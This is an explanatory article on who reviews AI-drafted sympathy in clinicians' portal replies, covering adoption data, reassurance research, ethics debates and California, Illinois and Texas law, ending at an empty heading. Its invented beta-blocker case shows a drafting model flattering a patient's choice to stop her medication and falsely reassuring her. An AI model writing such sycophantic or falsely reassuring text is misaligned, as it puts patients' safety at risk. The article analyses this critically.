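# Who reviews AI-written sympathy in clinicians' messages to patients

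## How AI drafts a clinician's reply, and what a comforting sentence can get wrong

A draft reply is a response to a patient's message that a language model writes for a clinician to edit, discard or send. Hospitals use these drafts to get through patients' online messages. Besides medical information, the drafts usually contain sympathy, encouragement and reassurance, written in the voice of the doctor or nurse who will sign them. Anyone with the patient's chart open can check a dose or test result in a draft against it. A busy reader may pass over a sentence such as "this usually settles" because it looks like courtesy, but it can be wrong, and a patient may act on it. It therefore matters who checks such sentences and how well they do it.

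### Why hospitals adopted drafting tools

A patient portal is a website or app where patients read parts of their medical record, book appointments and write to the people who treat them. MyChart, a widely used portal, belongs to Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) dates the spread of portal messaging from about 2010, after a US law, the HITECH Act, had pushed hospitals toward electronic records.

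Jane Long and colleagues measured the recent growth in patients' messages in a research letter published in JAMA in June 2026, using the records of about 140 million patients in Epic's pooled database. The average patient wrote 0.99 messages in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%, according to HealthDay's *Patient portals now routine part of health care* (2026). Over the same years, telephone calls fell by 6% but office visits rose by 17%, so the messages did not replace visits. Only 30% of patients sent any message in the first three months of 2025, but they wrote more than twice as often as senders had in 2020, according to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026). The number of people with an active Epic record also grew, from 94 million to 140 million, according to NYU Langone's *Digital health tools are reshaping healthcare*. With more patients and more messages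 per patient, the yearly total of patients' messages in Epic inboxes rose nearly fourfold.

Someone has to answer patients' messages, often in the evening. Guo and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,700 physicians in which requests for medical advice were associated with significantly more after-hours work. US insurers can now pay for some replies, if they involve a medical decision and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time over seven days. At Cleveland Clinic, charging has not reduced the number of messages, though the clinic still considers its billing policy worthwhile (Bruce, 2026, *Health systems charged for MyChart messages. The inbox kept growing anyway*). A tool that drafts each reply has obvious appeal under this workload, but the editorial JAMA published alongside the study recommended that hospitals evaluate how AI drafting affects quality of care, patients' trust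 and clinicians' workload before adopting it widely.

### From a patient's message to a signed reply

UW Health in Wisconsin and a large academic hospital in the Netherlands have described their set-ups in some detail. Both ran the tool inside Epic and used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so their accounts are a better guide to how the drafting process works than to how current models write.

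A patient first writes a message and picks its type. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, a question about symptoms or treatment is sent as a "Patient Medical Advice Request". It goes to a particular clinician, but other clinicians and office staff may also have permission to read and answer it, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*. The reviewer, who reads the draft reply before it is sent, may therefore not be the clinician the patient wrote to, and may have no clinical training.

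The software then sorts the message into one of four categories that Epic chose: general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. In the Dutch hospital, an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the sorting, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Each category has its own prompt, the text that the drafting model receives. The prompt contains instructions, the patient's message and selected facts from the chart, such as age, allergies, current medicines and future appointments. UW Health added the most recent clinical note, according to *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding*. If the patient phoned the clinic that morning and nobody recorded the call in one of those fields, the draft will not reflect it.

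Developers can instruct a model to write warmly. The prompt in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, a research project that worked with synthetic replies, called for short, "compassionate, and medically accurate" answers. It also told the model to ask follow-up questions when it lacked information.

The clinician then opens the inbox, finds the draft alongside the patient's message, and chooses either to start from the draft or to write a new reply. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the draft and nearly always edited it when they did. The finished reply goes out under the clinician's name. At the University of California San Diego it also carried a notice that reads, in part, "generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by a name. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians'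 Electronic Communication* reproduces a reply about a sore elbow and a knee that had improved. The physician cut the model's 103 words to 59 and kept the friendly opening. The notice was already at the foot of that draft before the physician edited it, so it shows the review the hospital expects, not whether one took place.

That physician's choice of what to keep may be typical. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarizes examples from one trial in which physicians rewrote the substance of drafts but kept the pleasantries.

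### Sympathy as part of the job

Sociologists call the work of offering those pleasantries "emotional labor," a term Arlie Russell Hochschild coined in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book about flight attendants and bill collectors. Interviewed for Scientific American's *Emotional Labor Is a Store Clerk Confronting a Maskless Customer*, Hochschild defined it as "the work we do to evoke or suppress feeling or emotion" in a paid job. Irene Götz quotes the book's definition, which refers to "a publicly observable facial and bodily display" that the worker sells for a wage. A funeral attendant who feigns sorrow is doing what Hochschild calls surface acting. In deep acting, the worker tries to feel the emotion.

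Eric Larson, a physician, and Xin Yao, then a doctoral student in business, applied the idea to doctors in *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (2005). They proposed that physicians think of empathy as emotional labor and practice it deliberately. They thought deep acting makes doctors better healers and more satisfied with their work, but accepted surface acting as a fallback when real understanding is out of reach. The University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005) gives the example of a patient whose values are entirely different from the doctor's.

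*Being kind in unkind spaces*, a study of empathy training in medical schools, describes objections to the proposal. Some scholars fear that an organization's rules about feeling serve the organization ahead of its staff and patients. Medical students complain that stock empathetic phrases crowd out the empathy they arrived with. According to *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in medical work* (2020), patients increasingly want emotional warmth from doctors, rather than the detached concern doctors offered in the mid-twentieth century.

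A drafted "I'm so sorry" doesn't fit either deep acting or surface acting very well, because the sentence appears on the screen before anyone has tried to feel or show anything. A clinician who reads the patient's message, feels for the patient and keeps the sentence has done something close to deep acting, although the AI wrote the words. A clinician who leaves it in because it was already there has done less than surface acting, which involves deciding what to show.

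### Reassurance that soothes and reassurance that explains

Sympathy is only part of what comforts people. Researchers who study pain separate reassurance aimed at a patient's feelings from reassurance aimed at the patient's understanding. *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) calls the first kind "affective" and the second "cognitive". Affective reassurance includes warmth, empathy and generic lines such as "I don't think you should worry". Cognitive reassurance is an explanation of what the symptoms mean, which serious diseases the doctor has excluded, what will probably happen next and what the plan is.

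Sources disagree about how soothing and explanation interact. Coia and Morley, whose model Pincus and colleagues set out to test, argued that soothing works quickly but wears off, and that a patient who feels soothed has little motivation to take in an explanation. The general practitioners interviewed for *'No need to worry'* believe nearly the opposite. They try to establish trust and comfort first because they think patients cannot change their minds about an illness until they feel safe.

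Pincus and colleagues went through 16,059 abstracts and found 16 studies that had measured both sorts of reassurance, explanation and soothing. In eight studies, patients who received more explanation left the consultation more satisfied, more confident of coping or less concerned. Seven studies linked explanation to better symptoms later on, and three to less use of health care. Soothing had mixed results on the day, and in three of the stronger studies the patients who received more of it went on to have worse symptoms or less improvement. This does not prove that comfort does harm, because doctors may well comfort most the patients who are already doing worst. However, two of the three studies adjusted for the patients' condition at the start, and the third found no link between how doctor and patient talked and how much pain the patient was in at the start.

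A later study from the same group, *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* (Holt, Mansell and colleagues, 2017), complicated this picture. The researchers asked 318 British patients with low back pain about their consultations, including how far their doctor had told them that everything would be fine. Patients who reported more of this generic reassurance had slightly less pain three months later, as did those who reported more explanation. Among patients at high psychological risk, though, more generic reassurance also went with more depression. The depression finding is weak because fewer than half of the patients returned the second questionnaire, and it disappeared when the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically.

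All of these studies concern consultations rather than written messages. Most of their patients had conditions that the doctor thought needed no further tests, and Holt and colleagues excluded anyone with warning signs of serious disease, so the reassurance measured was usually true. A reply sent through a patient portal may give the same reassurance to someone whom nobody has examined since the symptom began.

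### An invented example

The following case is invented. A woman of 71 takes a beta-blocker for high blood pressure, and nine days ago her doctor doubled the dose. She writes through the portal that she has felt dizzy ever since, mostly when she stands up, and that she stopped taking the pill two days ago. The model drafts this:

> I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. This is very common and usually settles. You did the right thing by listening to your body. The doctor is keeping a close eye on you.

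The comforting sentence contains an expression of sympathy, a prognosis, an endorsement and a claim about the patient's care. Each needs a different check, even though the sentence reads as a single kind thought.

"I'm so sorry you're feeling this way" expresses sympathy and makes no medical claim, so the reviewer can't check it against the chart. The reviewer has to judge whether it suits the message and whether the person signing would stand behind it. The doctor ordered the dose that seems to have made the patient dizzy, so the patient might take the sentence as an admission that the order was a mistake.

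"This is very common and usually settles" is a prognosis that depends on the pill being the cause of her dizziness. To check this, the reviewer would want to know her recent blood pressure and pulse, her other medicines, and whether she was dizzy before the change. Many people do get used to a higher dose by continuing to take it, but she has stopped. If she is still dizzy two days after her last pill, that is a reason to look for another cause.

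"You did the right thing by listening to your body" endorses a decision, and the patient will probably take that decision to be stopping her beta-blocker, though it could mean only noticing the symptom and writing in. Doctors generally tell patients not to stop beta-blockers abruptly, because heart rate and blood pressure can rebound, and the danger is greater for someone with heart disease. So the reviewer needs to know why she takes the drug and what else is wrong with her heart, and then has to decide whether she should stay off it, go back to the old dose or come in. A patient who hears that she was right to stop one drug on her own may also stop the next one.

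"The doctor is keeping a close eye on you" is a factual claim about what the doctor is doing. It is true if the doctor has arranged a call, a blood pressure check or an early appointment. The drafting model's prompt may have included the patient's future appointments, but a routine visit in six weeks doesn't make the sentence true. A nurse reviewing the draft may have to ask the doctor. If nobody is monitoring the patient closely, the honest choices are to delete the sentence or to book follow-up that makes it true.

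The draft's worst faults are omissions, including the lack of any question about whether she has fainted or fallen. A faint would change the whole reply, because it could mean her heart is beating too slowly or her blood pressure has dropped dangerously low. Asking would also have comforted her. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* lists gathering information as one of four components of reassurance, along with building a relationship, generic reassurance and explanation.

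The draft also lacks safety-net advice, which tells a patient which changes should make her seek help, and how soon. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* requires such advice to take the form "if x happens then do y", so a plain follow-up appointment does not count. The idea comes from the British general practitioner Roger Neighbour. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* quotes the three questions he gave doctors to ask themselves in 1987: What should happen if I am right? How will I know if I am wrong? What would I do then? The drafted reply answers the first question but not the other two.

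Doctors vary in how specifically they tell patients when to seek more help. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, a study of doctors' responses to written cases, most named particular symptoms, while a minority told the patient only to come back if worried. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* examined recorded calls in which doctors' warnings covered 182 symptoms or conditions, 83 of them specific new symptoms such as blackouts. For the dizzy patient, usable advice might be, "If you faint or have chest pain, call an ambulance. If you are still dizzy tomorrow, phone the clinic." That wording is invented, like the rest of the case, and a clinician would have to adapt it to her.

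### False reassurance, manipulation and sycophancy

False reassurance is a comforting statement, or an omission, that leaves a patient less worried than the facts warrant. A draft can falsely reassure even if every sentence in it is true. For example, dizziness after a dose increase may be common, but if a patient has fainted twice, a reply that calls her dizziness common and asks nothing leaves her calmer than she should be. The same words may be good reassurance for a patient who has not fainted and whose pulse and blood pressure are normal, so nobody can tell from the draft alone whether the reassurance is false.

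The likely harm is a delay in seeking help. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, a systematic review of people who had been through a cancer scare, found that an all-clear could make them slower to seek help later, because they put new symptoms down to the old harmless explanation. Some had also felt so poorly supported that they did not want to go back. The studies were largely qualitative and dealt with diagnoses, not portal messages, so they cannot show how often a soothing reply has this effect. But they make it plausible that a woman who has read that her dizziness is common will assume the same of a blackout.

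Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting emotion or trust instead of giving the person reasons, and it can use true statements. Suppose the clinic wants her back on the pill, and the draft reads, "The doctor cares so much about you and would hate to see you give up now." Every word could be true, but the message gives her no reason to take the drug, such as what untreated blood pressure might do to her, and it makes refusing feel like letting somebody down. The original line about a close eye would be manipulative if it were meant to stop her from writing again, but merely inaccurate if the model had misread an appointment list.

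Human doctors do some of this knowingly. In *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation*, an interview study on communicating test results, one general practitioner defended using a doctor's influence and thought it "okay to frame things a bit more positively than they technically are". The doctor's example was praising a patient's normal blood tests without adding that such tests cannot rule out cancer. The patient is then reassured by trust in the doctor rather than by reasons, and the reassurance may also be false, though a doctor who knows the patient can at least judge whether the missing caveat matters.

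On a broader view, nearly all drafted sympathy would be objectionable. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) lists "deceptive empathy" among the risks of AI in care, meaning empathy that exists in the words exchanged but not in any mind. On that view, a drafted "I'm so sorry" is suspect whatever it leads the patient to do. Under the narrower definition of manipulation, the sentence is a problem only if it is meant to influence her without giving her reasons.

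Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Models learn this partly from training on the answers people prefer. In a drafting tool, the user is technically the clinician, but the message in the prompt is the patient's, and the draft flatters the patient. The suspicious sentence here is "You did the right thing by listening to your body." It may not be false reassurance, if stopping was safe, and it is not necessarily steering her, since she has already stopped.

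Whether the praise is sycophantic depends on what the model would have written if she had reported the same dizziness but kept taking the pill. If it would then have congratulated her on sticking with the treatment, the praise was based on her choice rather than on medical reasons. A reviewer who sees only one message and one draft cannot make that comparison.

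## Who is responsible for the words: ethical arguments and legal rules

Critics of AI-drafted sympathy complain that nobody meant the words and that the words may be wrong. These problems are independent, since even a doctor who cares about a patient can send a mistaken "this usually settles". Telling the patient that AI wrote the message partly answers the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't correct a mistaken prognosis. Philosophers have written mostly about sincerity and legislators mostly about disclosure, so the accuracy of a comforting sentence depends largely on the person who reviews the draft.

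### The case against delegating sympathy

The most developed argument comes from bioethics, in Kreitmair's *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* (2025). Kreitmair starts from Hegel's idea of recognition, which means treating someone as a person whose reasons count, and invents a patient, Mrs. Miller, who has fainted twice and may have a narrowed heart valve. Mrs. Miller wants to postpone a test because her son has a new baby and she is booked to fly the next day. Her cardiologist asks about the son, hears that her husband died three years ago, says sorry, and still tells her that the test can't wait. The cardiologist takes her reasons seriously but doesn't let them decide the medical question, and never promises that she is fine.

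Kreitmair thinks a chatbot cannot give a patient recognition, because recognition has to come from someone who is free to withhold it, who is conscious enough to imagine another person's situation, and whom the patient could wrong in return. Hippocratic AI offers a chatbot called Linda that phones people after a hospital stay for heart failure. In a demonstration, Linda asks a patient what breed his dog is, and a caption explains that the chatbot is getting to know him. Kreitmair calls this "as-if recognition", since it makes no difference to Linda whether the man lives or dies. Kreitmair concludes that most clinical encounters between patients and chatbots are inadequate, but allows exceptions for plain transactions such as booking an appointment.

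Linda speaks to patients directly, whereas a draft reply goes through a clinician who meets all of Kreitmair's conditions. If the clinician reads the patient's message and decides that the words fit, the reply can carry recognition even though a model wrote it. A clinician who only skims the draft before sending it gives the patient as-if recognition under a human signature. That may be worse than a call from Linda, which at least introduces itself as an AI. For draft replies, then, Kreitmair's argument is less an objection to the tool than a requirement that the reviewer read the patient's message as well as the draft.

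The argument also applies to flattery. Kreitmair holds that a therapist's acceptance means something only because the therapist could have disapproved. Likewise, telling the dizzy patient that she "did the right thing" by stopping her pill is worthless to her if it comes from a model that would have praised her whatever she did. A doctor who knows why she takes the drug could say it honestly, or choose not to.

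In a 2023 commentary, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry proposed that people value another person's empathy partly because it takes effort that the person could have spent elsewhere. A model can produce sympathy for everyone with almost no effort, so its sympathy is no sign that a particular patient matters to anybody. This objection is about sincerity, but it also bears on accuracy, because a patient who receives two warm, personal paragraphs may infer that someone spent time on her symptoms. If nobody did, the message gives her false reassurance, even if every sentence in it is true.

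The sociologist Allison Pugh, who studies "connective labor", worries about what clinicians stop learning. AAMC's *Doctors, beware* (2025) quotes Pugh's definition of the term as "the forging of an emotional understanding of another person to create valuable outcomes". Connective labor makes another person feel seen, whereas emotional labor concerns the worker's own feelings. Pugh says connective labor matters for diagnosis because patients who feel unseen may hold back the truth. A doctor who treats diabetes told Pugh about an AI note-taker that ignored about the first 20 minutes of a visit, when doctor and patient discussed whether the patient still lived with a sister and who took the patient shopping. The doctor considered that conversation medically relevant.

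Pugh's point applies to draft replies if composing an answer is how a clinician works out what to ask. A nurse who writes the reply from scratch has to decide what the dizzy woman needs to hear, and might think of fainting while doing so, but a nurse who starts from a finished paragraph may not. This is plausible, but Pugh offers interviews as evidence and does not measure the effect. Pugh also predicts that health systems will fill any time AI saves with more patients, which would leave reviewers as hurried as before.

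Some of the concern is about training. In The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy*, Daliya Rizvi, a student and hospital volunteer, describes struggling with a difficult message to a patient and instinctively turning to ChatGPT. The result was compassionate and fluent, but Rizvi was unsettled by how natural the substitution felt. Rizvi fears that future clinicians will learn the phrases without learning to stay with someone who is suffering, or to admit uncertainty instead of filling a silence with reassurance. Admitting uncertainty would matter for accuracy too, but one student's experience is weak evidence that drafting tools erode that habit.

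### What defenders say

One reply is that medicine was full of performed sympathy before anyone automated it. Larson and Yao accepted surface acting as a fallback twenty years ago. Sensible Medicine's *Empathy in the Age of AI* describes how the writer Leslie Jamison, who played patients in medical students' examinations, noticed the performance long before chatbots. AI therefore did not bring insincerity into the clinic, but this is a weaker defense of drafted replies. A doctor who feigns concern face to face must still listen closely enough to do it at the right moments, whereas a clinician can send a draft without paying that much attention to the patient.

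Another reply is that without AI drafts, patients would often get no sympathy at all. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, writes that at least a third of general practitioners worldwide report burnout, with rates above 60% in some specialties, and that chronic stress depletes the capacity for empathy. Howick argues that giving AI the empathy while exhausted people do the technical work gets the division of labor backward, and that the remedy is to cut paperwork and give doctors time. Howick also notes that a recent review covered 15 studies comparing AI's written empathy with that of clinicians, and none measured harm, including missed warning signs. The burnout argument therefore supports giving patients some warmth, but it can't show that AI-drafted warmth is safe.

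In *Outsourcing empathy*, John Lantos, a pediatrician and bioethicist, discusses a randomized trial on a peer-support website where volunteers answered posts from people in distress. Readers judged the replies more empathic when volunteers received live suggestions from an AI coach than when they did not. Lantos suggests that many of a doctor's tasks, including empathy, may go to a machine that "will do it better and for less money". Whether a machine would do better depends on the task. The trial measured how empathic replies seemed, and peer supporters don't give medical instructions, such as whether to restart a beta-blocker.

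Patients might also benefit from sympathy they know to be simulated. *In praise of empathic AI* compares the experience to caring about a character in a television drama, and points to people who feel cared for by chatbot companions even though they know they are talking to software. But unlike a television viewer, a patient may act on the words, for example by staying home because of a sentence in a portal message.

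The defense that best fits AI-drafted replies is that a sender can adopt words someone else wrote, as people do when they sign a printed condolence card. Selinger (2024), in *Balancing Empathy and Accountability*, divides empathy into noticing what someone feels, sharing the feeling and wanting to help. A model can do at most a limited version of the first, while a doctor can do all three, so Selinger sees nothing wrong with a doctor using a model's phrasing, provided the doctor takes full responsibility for the message.

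Selinger retells an emergency doctor's story about a 96-year-old woman with fluid in her lungs, whose three children insisted on an intravenous drip that might have killed her. The doctor's own explanations failed, so he asked ChatGPT for one. ChatGPT's explanation opened with sympathy for the family's worry and described the correct treatment in detail, and the family stopped arguing. The sympathy accompanied reasons, so it was not manipulation, and the doctor had already decided on the treatment before he asked ChatGPT.

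It matters whether the doctor or the AI writes first. Selinger recommends that the doctor dictate a reply and the AI then make it sound kinder. With Epic's tool, the model drafts both the prognosis and the sympathetic wording, and the doctor reads them afterwards. Adopting another's words is honest when the sender already knows what the message should say, but it is harder for a clinician to form an independent medical judgment while reading one already written into a polished paragraph.

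None of these defenses addresses the objection that a comforting sentence may be false. A doctor can sincerely adopt a mistaken "this usually settles". The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing by Athmeya Jayaram and Kellie Owens, raises concerns about both sincerity and content. It warns of deception and of "empathy washing", the use of technology to create an appearance of concern while displacing people's emotional labor. It also warns that AI may produce replies that seem helpful but inappropriately reassure patients about worrying symptoms.

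According to Sensible Medicine, the philosopher and psychiatrist Jodi Halpern sees empathy as a form of reasoning that uses imagination, medical knowledge and close listening to understand what an illness means in a patient's life. By that definition, a draft that calls the dizzy woman's symptoms common without finding out whether she has fainted is unempathic as well as unsafe, even if it sounds kind. Reviewers who used this definition would have to check a draft's facts to judge its sympathy.

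### Physicians put the responsibility on the user

Physicians who use the drafting tools tend to place responsibility on whoever sends the message. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Back*, interviewed 21 physicians at the University of California, Irvine, who had used Epic's drafting tool for at least three months. Most had no ethical objection as long as a physician reviewed each message and controlled its content. One said the reply was "practically sent in my name", though not necessarily written by the sender, and considered this fully ethical. Another compared reviewing a draft to signing off on an answer from a nurse or a trainee, and said that if a physician fails to vet a message, "the ethics is on the part of the physician, not the AI".

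An AI drafting tool is only partly comparable to a trainee. A supervising doctor can ask a trainee why they wrote that the dizziness will settle, and learns over months which trainees to trust on which matters. A trainee may also have spoken to the patient. The drafting tool produces a finished text, and the physician has to work out what reasoning might support it.

The physicians doubted that everyone would review the drafts carefully. One expected that overworked medical assistants would "just point and click", sending patients inappropriate messages. Another said the real question was whether the physician thinks about the reply at all, a problem that exists without AI. Some thought giving patients a notice about AI was enough, while others wanted patients to consent. One psychiatrist removed the notice or avoided the drafts for patients with what they called "technology paranoia".

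These interviews show what physicians who had opted into the pilot believe, not what clinicians in general believe or do. The pilot included only physicians at that point, so nobody asked the assistants who supposedly click through. Hu and colleagues also correct their participants' view, adding that developers, data providers and regulators shape the risks too and share responsibility for them.

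### Why vigilance is a weak safeguard

Making the sender responsible for a message protects patients only if the sender can review it properly. In a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that hospitals rely too heavily on human vigilance to make AI safe, and propose designing systems that help people monitor it more effectively. Their criticism is about how attention works, so blaming a careless doctor afterwards does not answer it.

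The federal research agency AHRQ describes the main mechanism as vigilance decrement, in which people checking a system that rarely errs become less alert and miss the few errors it makes. Automation bias adds to this, particularly when staff are short of time or overloaded. Comforting sentences look like an especially bad case because most are harmless. A reviewer may read hundreds of "I'm so sorry" openings before reaching one attached to a dangerous prognosis. Improving the models could make the remaining errors harder to notice.

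Clinicians may also have good reason to defer to AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must document and justify the decision, and risks a lawsuit if the tool was right. They argue that "clinician in the loop" policies, which US, European and World Health Organization bodies all recommend, move responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. A clinician reviewing a draft reply can delete "this usually settles" without any paperwork, but it is harder to notice that the sentence needs deleting.

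Selinger proposes adding friction, meaning features that deliberately slow people down. Software could lock a message until the doctor had spent a minimum time on it, or occasionally ask the doctor a question about its content before sending. Milder versions would highlight the AI's wording or remind doctors to check it. Highlighting might suit comforting sentences, since it would draw attention to text that reads like courtesy. With only a timer, doctors might learn to wait without checking the message. Selinger calls for research on which of these features work.

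The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a proposal that hospitals and regulators define narrow, clear roles for clinicians who oversee AI, backed by training and continuing monitoring. In the longer run, regulators would evaluate some AI systems as tools that can work without a clinician's constant supervision. For a drafting tool, that would mean checking how often its unedited replies falsely reassure patients, rather than assuming a reviewer will fix them.

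### California's notice and its exemption

California has the most relevant law, AB 3030, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to add a notice when they use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. Letters and emails must carry the notice prominently at the start, and chats must display it throughout. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Purely administrative messages, such as those about billing or scheduling, are exempt. The duty was still in place in 2026, when the official digest of a new bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), described it as existing law.

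Most draft replies are exempt from this duty because the law requires neither the notice nor the contact instructions if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. Lawmakers added this exemption while the bill was under discussion (Medical Board of California, 2024).

Under the law, a physician or registered nurse qualifies as a reviewer. California doesn't license medical assistants, so a reply that only an assistant has checked still needs the notice. The reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own clinician or have ever treated the patient.

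The text does not define review. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the chart, read the patient's original message, or keep a record of the review. A provider who reads the dizzy woman's draft for typing errors could at least argue that they had "read and reviewed" it.

AB 3030 covers the reply to the dizzy woman because the message concerns her health, and it does not distinguish the sympathy from the prognosis. As LexBlog notes, the law does not directly regulate what such messages contain. A falsely reassuring reply complies if it carries the notice or if a licensed provider has reviewed it and allowed it to be sent.

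The institution or the physician is responsible for violations. State regulators enforce the rule against licensed hospitals and clinics, and the state's medical boards enforce it against physicians. The rule specifies no fine, and regulators and boards rely on their existing powers. Omitting a required notice is the only violation the rule creates, so a patient harmed by a reviewed message would have to rely on ordinary malpractice law.

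The exemption makes sense if review is good, because a message that a competent person has checked needs less of a warning. It also addresses the Irvine physicians' concern that patients who see the notice may think no doctor read their message. But when review is poor, more patients receive false reassurance without a notice. Suppose a clinic's model writes 1,000 draft replies and 20 of them contain false reassurance. If nobody reviewed them, all 20 would go out with a notice at the top and a way to reach a human. If nurses review every draft and catch 15, five patients receive false reassurance without a notice. If the nurses skim and catch only two, 18 patients do.

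Those 18 patients may be worse off than if nobody had reviewed their messages, because they get no warning and the clinician's name gives them more reason to trust what they read. Whether patients would heed a warning is a separate question for the studies of patients. Patients can't tell a careful review from a hurried one, and the clinic may not know either unless it measures how its staff review. California has in effect replaced the notice with clinician review, so the value of that exchange depends on how many bad drafts reviewers catch.

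### Judgment, and who pays when it fails

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed AB 1979, a broader law on AI in clinical care. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a license, or using AI to guide unlicensed staff in performing one. When AI output informs a patient's care, they must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

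AB 1979 doesn't mention draft replies, but it could affect them in two ways. An AI that sent the dizzy woman unreviewed advice about her beta-blocker would probably be performing a licensed function, even if the message carried a notice. If so, clinics will have to rely on review for such messages, which will then normally go out without a notice. A medical assistant who sends medical advice drafted by an AI might also be doing work that requires a license under the AI's guidance. Regulators and courts haven't yet said whether either reading is right.

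California's AB 1979 exempts communication that "does not involve the application of professional judgment", such as automatic reminders. A bare "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way" might qualify. "This usually settles" looks like professional judgment, even though it serves the same soothing purpose. The exemption is therefore the closest California comes to distinguishing sympathy from prognosis, though the drafters seem to have been thinking of appointment reminders.

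The law protects the *ability* to exercise judgment. Earlier versions, whose official summaries appear in CalMatters, were stricter. One would have required a licensed professional to exercise judgment when reviewing and approving a clinical decision based on AI output, and would have prohibited decisions based solely on that output. Lawmakers first replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", then dropped the prohibition. A clinic could satisfy the final wording by letting staff edit drafts and giving them time to do so, even if a particular nurse never edited one.

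The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979 quotes the bill's author, Mia Bonta, as saying that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", citing a study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. The analysis, which covers a July version of the bill, lists Epic among the opponents.

When a message harms someone, the clinician who signed it is the obvious person to blame. According to The Hastings Center, clinicians remain legally responsible for everything sent under their names. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of another bill, AB 2575, states that California law lets physicians use AI in their work and that physicians must meet the standard of care, which is the skill and care that other reasonably careful physicians would show in similar circumstances.

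The law addresses false reassurance through the standard of care. Suppose a drafted message tells a 71-year-old woman who has stopped taking her beta-blocker that her dizziness usually settles, without asking whether she has fainted. A court would ask whether a careful physician would have sent that message. It would not need to decide whether the wording was too warm, and who first wrote it would make little difference.

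A clinician's review might affect whether anyone else has to pay for harm. California law already stops developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (CalMatters, 2026). AB 2575 would also have stopped a company or hospital whose clinical decision-support system hurt a patient from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's fault and the harm. The bill would still have let defendants present evidence that the clinician shared the fault, and it would have barred employers from punishing staff merely for overriding an AI's output or relying on it.

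The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 2575. A coalition of health care and business groups said the bill would create "perverse liability incentives" and overwhelm clinicians with disclosures. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), judgment stays with the clinician, but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law. Vendors and hospitals can still try to blame the reviewer, though they may not win. AB 2575 might not have covered drafting tools anyway, because it applied to systems that inform clinical decisions.

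### Illinois, Texas and professional guidance

Unlike California's law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Illinois passed in August 2025, explicitly covers comforting words. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients, which it defines to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Therapists may still use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but they are fully responsible for what it produces. They must review and approve any treatment recommendation or plan it generates, though the act does not define what a review involves. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The act applies only to therapy, so it would not cover a primary care reply about blood pressure pills. Even in therapy, its ban is aimed at AI that interacts with clients directly.

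Two Texas laws passed in 2025 require disclosure of AI use. SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards and tell patients about the AI. HB 149 requires health care providers to disclose AI used in a service or treatment, normally by the date the service begins. Neither law has an exemption like California's for messages a clinician has reviewed, so reviewing a message does not remove the duty to disclose. But patients can't learn from a general disclosure at the start of treatment which later messages began as AI drafts, and neither law covers tone. Practitioners or providers who break the rules face penalties, while ordinary malpractice law still determines responsibility for a bad reply.

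Professional bodies mostly repeat that the physician is accountable. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 under which physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should apply their own judgment to its output. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends that hospitals set up oversight of their AI tools, inform patients where appropriate, monitor the tools' performance after installation and report safety problems. It does not specify who should read a draft reply or how. A hospital following the monitoring advice could still sample replies its staff had approved and count how many were falsely reassuring. The California, Illinois and Texas laws do not require this.

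## What AI drafts say compared with what clinicians write

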